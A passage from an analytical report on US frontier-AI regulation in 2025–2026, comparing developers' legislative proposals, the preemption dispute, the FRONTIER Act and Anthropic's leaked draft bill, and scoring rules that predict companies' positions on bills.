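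Meta rejects the idea of review before release. It proposes instead that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, and warns that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Officials might therefore learn about the pathogen problem earlier than under any other plan, but would have no power to act on it. Of the four companies, Meta comes closest to accepting a voluntary commitment that it does not propose as law. It signed the Joint Commitment, whose signatories promised to hire external auditors, but Pielemeier and colleagues find no mention of external audits in Zuckerberg's essay.

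Microsoft once asked for more than any of them. In 2023 it proposed that developers notify the government of large training runs, and that a new regulator license both advanced models before deployment and the data centres that train them. The regulator could then have blocked a model's release by refusing a licence. But Congress was nowhere near creating such a regulator in 2023, and the next year Microsoft sided with opponents of the much milder SB 1047. Its current view is harder to establish. Its president, Brad Smith, has complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", but he was criticising the present patchwork, and it isn't clear from this whether Microsoft still wants licences. In November 2026, Pielemeier and colleagues still had to rely on the 2023 document for Microsoft's positive proposals.

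OpenAI came out against "blanket" safe harbours from liability only weeks after it disowned the Illinois shield. Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard, because it leaves open whether a company could use its compliance with the federal rules as a defence. OpenAI's position would also permit a partial safe harbour. Under Anthropic's more exact text, obeying the federal law would give a developer no immunity and no presumption in its favour in a state lawsuit.

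OpenAI's blueprint calls for a federal law that would preempt state laws but, at least on paper, bind the company more tightly than they do. It builds on the California, New York and Illinois laws and adds the CAISI evaluation and periodic technical assessments by certified outsiders. These assessments resemble the evaluations OpenAI opposed in Massachusetts, which supports the company's claim that it objected partly because a state, rather than the federal government, would impose them. Preemption would protect OpenAI from future state requirements.

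Khan warns that Congress can displace state laws in a day, but that CAISI would need years to develop the test methods and certify the assessors. In the meantime, developers could face less binding law than they do now. OpenAI proposes preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", but enacting the framework could satisfy that condition long before anyone can carry out the evaluations.

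### From the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to the Great American AI Act

The dispute over preemption began before any of these proposals existed. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a clause in President Trump's budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without enacting a federal standard in place of state rules. Amodei opposed the moratorium because he thought ten years was far too long at the current pace of progress, and he asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Reason quotes a reply from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said the real choice was between a federal transparency rule and intrusive state regimes with audits, liability and even criminal penalties. States did move on to audits, as Chilson expected, and Anthropic supported them.

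On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A second attempt through ordinary legislation would need Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster, and an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI put the number at seven at the time. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republicans tried to use the annual defence bill instead, but dropped the clause in December. It also cites a Forbes estimate that the two sides' lobbying was worth $150 million.

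That same month, Trump signed an executive order that laid the groundwork for preemption, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). An executive order can't repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to preempt them. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration's framework would still let states protect children and consumers with laws of general application, but would not let them regulate AI development.

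A federal law that drew this line between developing AI and using it would override state laws on catastrophic risk, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all regulate development. It would leave many state laws on present harms in place, which is surprising if developers fear those laws most. OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line in roughly the same place, since both would leave child safety to the states.

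In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*. In return for this preemption, it offered rules for frontier developers, along with sections on cybersecurity, the workforce and AI literacy, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. It would also have given CAISI a permanent basis in law. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the act could displace all three state frontier laws.

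Trahan argued that the draft reshaped state power without removing it, since states would still deal with discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption. Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

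### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part of the draft on frontier models and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) notes that it could become the first comprehensive US framework for overseeing frontier AI. According to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits, and report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill's preemption is narrower than the draft's.

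The release also includes praise from outside groups. The sponsor's office selected it, but some comes from tough critics. Charlie Bullock, who had called OpenAI's Illinois bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever, called this one "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The Alliance for a Better Future praised the bill's emergency powers. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted a guarantee that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Khan had made the same point about OpenAI's blueprint.

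*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI models. OpenAI partially endorsed the bill in mid-September. The bill's audits and emergency powers place it somewhere between OpenAI's blueprint and the stronger versions of Anthropic's framework. One would therefore have expected Anthropic to ask Congress for the bill or something stricter.

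### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

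Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would displace some state AI laws as well.

Anthropic's spokesperson said that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. It matched them in outline but narrowed the terms for a veto. Under the June framework, a "significant" risk was enough for a veto, and an agency could also act if a developer failed to publish its reports or hired an unqualified evaluator. In the pathogen example, an evaluator might conclude that the model would probably contribute to an attack within a few years. That is surely a significant risk, but a company's lawyers could dispute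 for a long time whether it is imminent.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The word "only" matters here because a law that lists the sole grounds for blocking a model can remove powers that officials might find in other laws. Hashim also feared that a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quoted a description of safety advocates as "viscerally angry", and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive.

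Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in legislative language, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped to see in law. Some of Anthropic's ideas were too recent to put into a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company shows what it is asking for when it circulates a bill, and that Anthropic's decision to offer this one as a template was a very bad sign.

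Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here. In its framework, Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures the company proposes. As reported, the draft combined some preemption with a weaker veto, so it seems not to meet that condition. It would still have given the government the power to block models, which OpenAI, Google and Meta do not propose. Anthropic's private draft differs considerably from its public position, but both are more binding than what its rivals request.

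### Would mandatory rules written by developers still be self-regulation?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, a week after OpenAI called for mandatory rules. They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set enforceable safety standards, and to make federal law a floor on which states could build. Their point was that a rule can be compulsory and still leave the company in charge, as the dispute over OpenAI's own framework in California had already illustrated.

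Khan argues that even a neutral law needs tests, and that whoever defines the tests decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI the formal author of the methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. But CAISI would work out those methods with the developers and rely on measurements that the developers supply. Khan calls a neutral statute based on industry-authored benchmarks "in effect, an industry regime".

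Lehane writes that laboratories now largely set their own rules and that public standards should replace this private system. He thinks an imperfect law in 2026 is better than a perfect one later. Anthropic worries that a government could block a model for reasons unrelated to safety, so it would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. Google argues that an industry-backed body can move faster than a regulator.

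The most practical argument for involving industry is that the government lacks the expertise. Khan concedes that some industry input is unavoidable, but wants published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say. Khan also asks why private assessors are needed, since they make sense when a government has too many products to check and there are only about five frontier developers. Anthropic partly agrees, and writes in its framework that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluator's work. Although developers' expertise is a good reason for them to help design a test, it is a poor reason to let them decide whether they have passed it.

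The charge of self-regulation therefore fits some proposals much better than others. It fits Google's well, unless FARO's federal supervisor could overrule FARO's standards. It fits OpenAI's in part, because CAISI would examine the model and the developer would have to publish the findings, but the developer would still decide whether to release it. It fits Anthropic's June framework least, because an outsider's finding could stop a release against the developer's will. In each case, it matters less that a company wrote the first draft, because Congress can rewrite it.

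### Congress in December 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) tried again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies with access like an employee's, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits go beyond the June framework, which dealt mainly with models that a developer was ready to use or release. Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators and describes this and other measures as first steps towards following the outline voluntarily. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

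Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. In September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found legislators more willing to regulate AI but doubted they would act quickly. OpenAI asked Congress to act before adjourning, which now looks unlikely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal AI legislation as largely stalled. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse.

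Democrats will then control both chambers. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework and concede less to the industry on preemption. OpenAI and Google might then have to choose between a strict federal law that leaves states free to regulate AI and no federal law at all, which would test their positions harder than anything in 2026. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

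## Which explanation predicts developers' positions best?

One way to compare the explanations is to turn each into a simple rule, apply it to the positions described so far, and count how often it predicts them correctly. The result depends on how one interprets public positions, because a company that endorses a bill may want it, or may expect some law to pass and consider this one the least damaging.

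### Do companies want what they endorse?

Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, faced this problem when they studied how far employers had shaped the American welfare state. They distinguish what a firm wants from what it supports after working out what it can get, which they call an "induced" or "strategic" preference. If a legislature is considering only two laws on frontier AI, one requiring an audit and another that also bans dangerous releases, a company that wants no regulation will support the audit alone because that is closer to no regulation. Its support shows that it prefers the audit to the stricter law, but not that it would choose an audit over no law.

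OpenAI's support for SB 315, the Illinois audit law, may be an example. In *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a Politico article about Lehane, Bordelon (2026) called the company's campaign for state laws a "backup strategy" for when friendly federal legislation stalled. Bordelon's phrase fits the order of events, since OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws about a year before it endorsed any state bill on catastrophic risk.

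Hacker and Pierson also argue that deciding which options a legislature considers can matter more than the final vote. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers sought a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists" and modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws, so industry had some influence over the choice that OpenAI later faced. But the bill's audit requirement went beyond both laws, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct under SB 53, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that the company accepted it.

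Strategic positions can also make a company look less willing to accept regulation than it is. If Amodei is right that Anthropic backed transparency laws because little more seemed politically possible, then its endorsement of SB 53 was strategic too, but the company would have preferred a stricter law.

Some firms sincerely want binding laws. Hacker and Pierson describe how American employers came to favour compulsory workers' compensation in the early twentieth century because injury lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable. They cite a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers in which 95% of employers favoured automatic compensation. A developer worried about negligence suits could want a binding law for the same reason, if the law made its liability more predictable. The liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 would have had that effect, but SB 53 and SB 315 do not change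 ordinary liability.

Endorsements made after a law has passed are the weakest evidence. Hacker and Pierson give three reasons why firms might come to support a law they once fought: they see little chance of repealing it, they have managed to soften it in practice, or they have changed their minds. Any of these could explain OpenAI's later praise for SB 53, which the company "ultimately endorsed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*.

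TechNet's position on SB 243, California's chatbot law, shows that such a change can mean little. The association opposed the bill in September 2025. Four months later TechNet (2026), with the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA, opposed a proposal to tighten it, arguing that SB 243 "has not yet been fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". TechNet was defending a law it had wanted Newsom to veto, because the alternative was a stricter one. Adapting to a law may not lead firms to accept it, either. Paster (2015), in *Bringing Power Back In*, a review of research on business and the welfare state, asks whether adaptation reconciles employers to a reform or radicalises them.

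Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, uses business groups' positions on Medicare to show how researchers go wrong when they ignore strategic misrepresentation. Coding rules can reduce this problem but can't remove it. The count below leaves out endorsements made after a legislature's final vote, as well as developers' own proposals, which a company can be expected to support. But it still includes OpenAI's endorsement of SB 1119, the law on children's chatbots, which came only days before the final vote, when the bill was very likely to pass.

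### Who speaks for a company?

Trade associations sometimes oppose bills that their members support. TechNet, which has announced OpenAI as a member, objected to the audit provision in Illinois's SB 315, while OpenAI testified for the bill. CCIA also opposed the bill. Google and Meta belong to CCIA, and neither seems to have taken a position of its own.

An association might say what its members think but would rather not say themselves, which would make its position a better guide to their views than their own statements. But an association also represents many companies that will never train a frontier model, and it can oppose a bill on their behalf. OpenAI's own testimony is surely better evidence of its position than TechNet's complaint. There is no such testimony from Google or Meta, so CCIA's opposition could reflect their views or another member's.

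Lobbying expenditure doesn't show which explanation predicts developers' positions best. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. That shows the two companies cared about the bill, but not whether they were trying to stop it or to change a few clauses.

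Leading the Future is harder to interpret. It is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says that the group aims to fight "burdensome regulation", including liability requirements and safety testing before release.

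In December 2025 Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress, in an advertisement that said the Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", as Lapowsky reported. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future and Public First, the two largest AI super PAC networks, spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Public First favours AI regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which is part of that network, so both sides of the industry were funding election campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors.

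Brockman's money may be evidence of OpenAI's position, since he helps run the company and a large donation costs much more than a letter to a legislator. But Lehane says OpenAI does not directly fund any super PAC, and the company's official position moved in the opposite direction. Five months after the attack on Bores, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which includes an audit requirement that the RAISE Act never had. In June it asked Congress for government evaluations before release, a kind of testing that Leading the Future was set up to resist.

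OpenAI and its president may have disagreed, or the company may have kept its options open. Brockman later told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By then, spending money to oppose all regulation had become a poor investment, whatever the donors believed.

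The count therefore uses only what a developer said or did in its own name, with one partial exception for xAI. Because Musk controls the company, his post about SB 1047 and X's lawsuit against Minnesota count as xAI's positions, though both attributions are doubtful.

### What the existing trackers record

Three existing compilations cover parts of this record. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* lists registered positions and public statements, mostly on state bills and preemption. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine developers, including Chinese and European ones, and has tracked their policy positions over several editions. Pielemeier and colleagues compare five developers' proposals.

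| Tracker | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| *AI companies' policy advocacy* | US developers' positions on bills and preemption, to September 2025 | Present harms; everything in 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Positions on SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, the EU's AI Act and preemption, to June 2026 | Microsoft; bills on chatbots and deepfakes; the Massachusetts evaluations |
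| Pielemeier and colleagues | Developers' own plans for regulation, to November 2026 | xAI; positions on other people's bills |

The trackers sometimes disagree because they treat indirect evidence differently. *AI companies' policy advocacy* counts OpenAI's letter to Newsom as opposition to SB 53, but the Future of Life Institute does not. The institute does treat TechNet's opposition as evidence of Google's position, although OpenAI has also been a TechNet member. On the RAISE Act, the institute lists no position for Anthropic, while *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) says that Anthropic backed New York's legislation. Tokmakov gives no date, so this could refer to the strong bill of June 2025 or the weaker text that replaced it.

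The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names Meta and Microsoft as supporters of the framework and of the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. These positions are in the companies' own names, but the count below excludes them, along with positions on preemption of state AI rules, because they concern removing obligations. The exclusions make the industry look friendlier to regulation than it was, because OpenAI, Meta and Google were all pushing to block state AI rules in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

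### The rules and the record

Each entry below records one developer's position on one measure at one date as support, opposition or mixed. A signature counts as support, and a registered position of "oppose unless amended" counts as opposition. Conditional or partial support counts as mixed.

Five rules try to predict the entries:

- The harm rule predicts support if a measure deals with catastrophic risk, and opposition if it deals only with present harm.
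- The voluntary rule predicts support if a developer can decline the obligations, and opposition if it can't.
- The control rule predicts support if the developer keeps control of the safety standard and gains no new liability, and opposition otherwise.
- The federal rule predicts support for anything above the level of a US state, and opposition to state measures. Counting the Seoul and EU texts as "federal" is generous, but the developers' complaint is about a patchwork of states.
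- The company rule predicts that each developer will do what it usually does with that sort of measure, with pledges and codes as one sort and bills and laws as the other.

The last column of the table lists which of the first four rules predict support. Any of the four that it doesn't list predicts opposition. A question mark means the entry is doubtful.

| Measure | Support | Oppose | Mixed | No position found | Rules predicting support |
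|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To December 2025** | | | | | |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | | | xAI | Harm, voluntary, control, federal |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | All six | | | | Harm, voluntary, control, federal |
| SB 1047, 2024 | xAI (?) | Google, Meta (?), Microsoft (?), OpenAI | Anthropic (?) | | Harm |
| AB 3211 on AI labels, 2024 | OpenAI | | | Other five | None |
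| White House imagery commitments, 2024 | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | | | Google, Meta, xAI | Voluntary, control, federal |
| NO FAKES Act, 2024–25 | Google, OpenAI | | | Other four | Federal |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Meta | | | Other five | Federal |
| Minnesota's deepfake law, 2025 | | xAI (?) | | Other five | None |
| EU general-purpose code, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Meta | xAI | | Harm, voluntary, federal |
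| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | | | Other five; OpenAI (?) | Harm, control |
| AB 1064 on children's chatbots, 2025 | | OpenAI | | Other five | None |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | | | OpenAI (?) | Other five; Anthropic (?) | Harm |
| **From January 2026** | | | | | |
| Illinois SB 3444 | OpenAI in April (?) | Anthropic | OpenAI in May | Other four | Harm, voluntary, control |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Anthropic | | | Other five | Harm |
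| Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic, OpenAI | | | Other four | Harm, control |
| Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona chatbot bills | Google | | | Other five | None |
| EU labelling code | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | | | xAI | Voluntary, federal |
| Massachusetts evaluations | Anthropic | Google, OpenAI | | Other three | Harm |
| SB 1119 on children's chatbots | OpenAI | | | Other five | None |
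| FRONTIER Act | | | OpenAI (?) | Other five | Harm, federal |
| Joint Commitment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | | | Microsoft | Harm, voluntary, control, federal |

Measures that cover both kinds of harm are classified as catastrophic, which helps the harm rule because developers signed most of them. The three chatbot bills that Google backed count once because their wording was similar. SB 3444 counts as voluntary because it made the safety framework a condition of the liability shield rather than a duty. OpenAI counts as mixed on the RAISE Act because, according to Tokmakov, it pressed Governor Hochul to match California's law, which is neither a request for a veto nor support for the June text.

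Of the table's 56 entries, 41 are support, 10 are opposition and 5 are mixed. The rules don't predict mixed positions, so the score covers the other 51.

### How often is each rule right?

In each cell, the first number is for the period to December 2025 and the second for 2026.

| | Pledges and codes | Bills and laws | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | 19 + 10 = 29 | 12 + 10 = 22 | 31 + 20 = 51 |
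| Harm rule | 15 + 5 = 20 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 19 + 10 = 29 |
| Voluntary rule | 18 + 10 = 28 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 24 + 13 = 37 |
| Control rule | 15 + 5 = 20 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 22 + 10 = 32 |
| Federal rule | 18 + 10 = 28 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 27 + 13 = 40 |
| Company rule | 18 + 10 = 28 | 7 + 7 = 14 | 25 + 17 = 42 |
| Always predict support | 18 + 10 = 28 | 6 + 7 = 13 | 24 + 17 = 41 |

The totals in the last column are misleading, and the bills are a better test of the rules. Developers signed in 28 of the 29 scored entries on pledges and codes, so any rule that predicts signatures does well there. The control rule scores only 20 because outsiders wrote the standards in the EU codes. It would also score 28 if the codes counted as leaving control with developers, on the ground that signing is optional.

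No rule predicts positions on the bills well. The company rule is right 14 times out of 22, one more than predicting support every time. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 14 right about one time in seven.

**The voluntary rule** was right about half of the bills before 2026 and three out of ten afterwards. Four of its six correct predictions before 2026 came from a single bill, SB 1047. In 2026 it failed to predict both companies' support for the Illinois audit, OpenAI's support for SB 1119, Google's for the chatbot bills, and Anthropic's for three bills in all.

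The harm rule predicts nearly the opposite of developers' positions on the bills. Developers supported present-harm bills in six of eight entries, but catastrophic-risk bills in only seven of fourteen. This doesn't show that they prefer rules on present harm, because three of the six were endorsements of federal deepfake laws that require little of companies as makers of AI models. The industry also mostly fought bills on chatbots or discrimination through associations, whose positions this count excludes. OpenAI's opposition to AB 1064 is the only case of a developer opposing a chatbot bill in its own name.

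The control rule is right in ten of the fourteen entries on catastrophic-risk bills, but in only two of the eight on present harm. Three of its four misses on catastrophic risk are Anthropic's positions. Anthropic supported SB 3261 and the Massachusetts evaluations, both of which would have given outsiders a say over its safety judgements, and it opposed the shield in SB 3444. For the other developers, the control rule is right in eight of nine entries, and the only miss is Musk's personal post about SB 1047. But the voluntary rule is right in seven of the same nine entries and the federal rule in six, so the control rule leads the voluntary rule by only one entry, OpenAI's support for SB 315.

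Removing the liability condition from the control rule also changes none of the predictions, because every bill in the table that would have created new liability would have taken control of the standard away from the developer as well. OpenAI's support for SB 1119 suggests that new liability alone would not have been decisive.

The federal rule predicted nine of twelve positions correctly before 2026, but only three of ten afterwards. Its decline reflects OpenAI's turn to the states as much as Anthropic's support for state bills. Only three scored entries concern federal bills, all of them about deepfakes, because OpenAI's partial support for the FRONTIER Act is classed as mixed and the developers' own federal plans are excluded. Including those plans would raise the federal rule's score and lower the voluntary rule's, but it would mostly show that developers support their own proposals.

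Developers' preference for federal law is slightly odd given Hacker and Pierson's history. They argue that American business was strongest when states made social policy, because a firm could threaten to move to another state. That threat is weak here because California's frontier law would still apply to a developer that moved its headquarters, as SB 1047 would have. This gives developers more reason to prefer negotiating once in Washington to negotiating with fifty states.

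**The company rule** needs the most caution because it is tested on the same positions used to work out each company's usual position. OpenAI supported five of its eight scored bills, Anthropic four of five, Google two of four, Meta and xAI one of two each, and Microsoft none of one. Predicting each company's more common position, or either one in a tie, gets 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 14 of the 22 positions right. A proper forecast for 2026 would use only earlier positions. OpenAI had supported two bills and opposed two, and Google had supported one and opposed one, so their records would have given no prediction. Anthropic's single earlier endorsement would have predicted support, which was correct in three cases out of four. The exception was SB 3444, which would have reduced developers' obligations.

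### What changes if the doubtful entries change?

Ten entries could reasonably have gone another way. The recount changes all of them at once:

- Musk's post on SB 1047 and X's Minnesota lawsuit drop out, because neither came from xAI as a developer.
- Meta's position on SB 1047 becomes mixed, since it registered only "concerns", and Microsoft's drops out for lack of a registered position.
- Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 becomes support, because it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.
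- OpenAI becomes an opponent of SB 53 and of the June version of the RAISE Act.
- Anthropic becomes a supporter of the RAISE Act.
- OpenAI's April support for SB 3444 becomes mixed, and its partial support for the FRONTIER Act becomes support.

The evidence on Meta and Microsoft can be read either way. *California’s Approach to AI Governance*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that most companies SB 1047 would have covered had "major reservations", which could mean they opposed the bill or wanted it amended.

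The choice of measures matters as well as the coding, so the next table also shows the original count without SB 1047, and then with three extra entries for the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute records that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI lobbied in 2022 and 2023 to weaken the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The recount treats this lobbying as opposition, although the companies wanted to change the Act, not defeat it.

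| Correct predictions on bills and laws | Original | Doubtful entries changed | Without SB 1047 | With the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | 22 | 22 | 17 | 25 |
| Harm rule | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Voluntary rule | 9 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Control rule | 12 | 9 | 8 | 15 |
| Federal rule | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Company rule | 14 | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Always predict support | 13 | 14 | 12 | 13 |

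The control rule correctly predicts between 9 out of 22 and 15 out of 25 positions, depending on choices that a careful reader could make either way. It never does worse than the voluntary rule because the two rules differ on only two bills in the table, SB 53 and SB 315, where the control rule predicts support. Anthropic backed both bills and OpenAI backed SB 315. Only OpenAI's disputed opposition to SB 53 contradicts the control rule's prediction for these bills.

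### How much weight can the count bear?

The 22 entries are a small sample, and they are not independent. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 13 of them. Four of the nine cases of opposition concern one bill, SB 1047, and companies could read one another's letters about it before writing their own. Legislators also copied text from state to state, so a company that had accepted a clause in California often faced the same clause in Illinois.

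The measures were included because somebody found them worth reporting, usually because a developer had taken a surprising or prominent position. A routine bill that every company quietly opposed is much less likely to appear. The 15 bills and laws also give 90 combinations of company and measure, 65 of which have no position from the company itself. If companies publicly support the bills they like and leave their associations to oppose the rest, the count overstates their support.

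Another weakness of the control rule is that it was framed with SB 53 and the Illinois and Massachusetts bills already in view, so its success with those bills is not an independent test. New York's S10456, which would have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks, would be a better test. The control rule predicts that every developer will oppose the bill.
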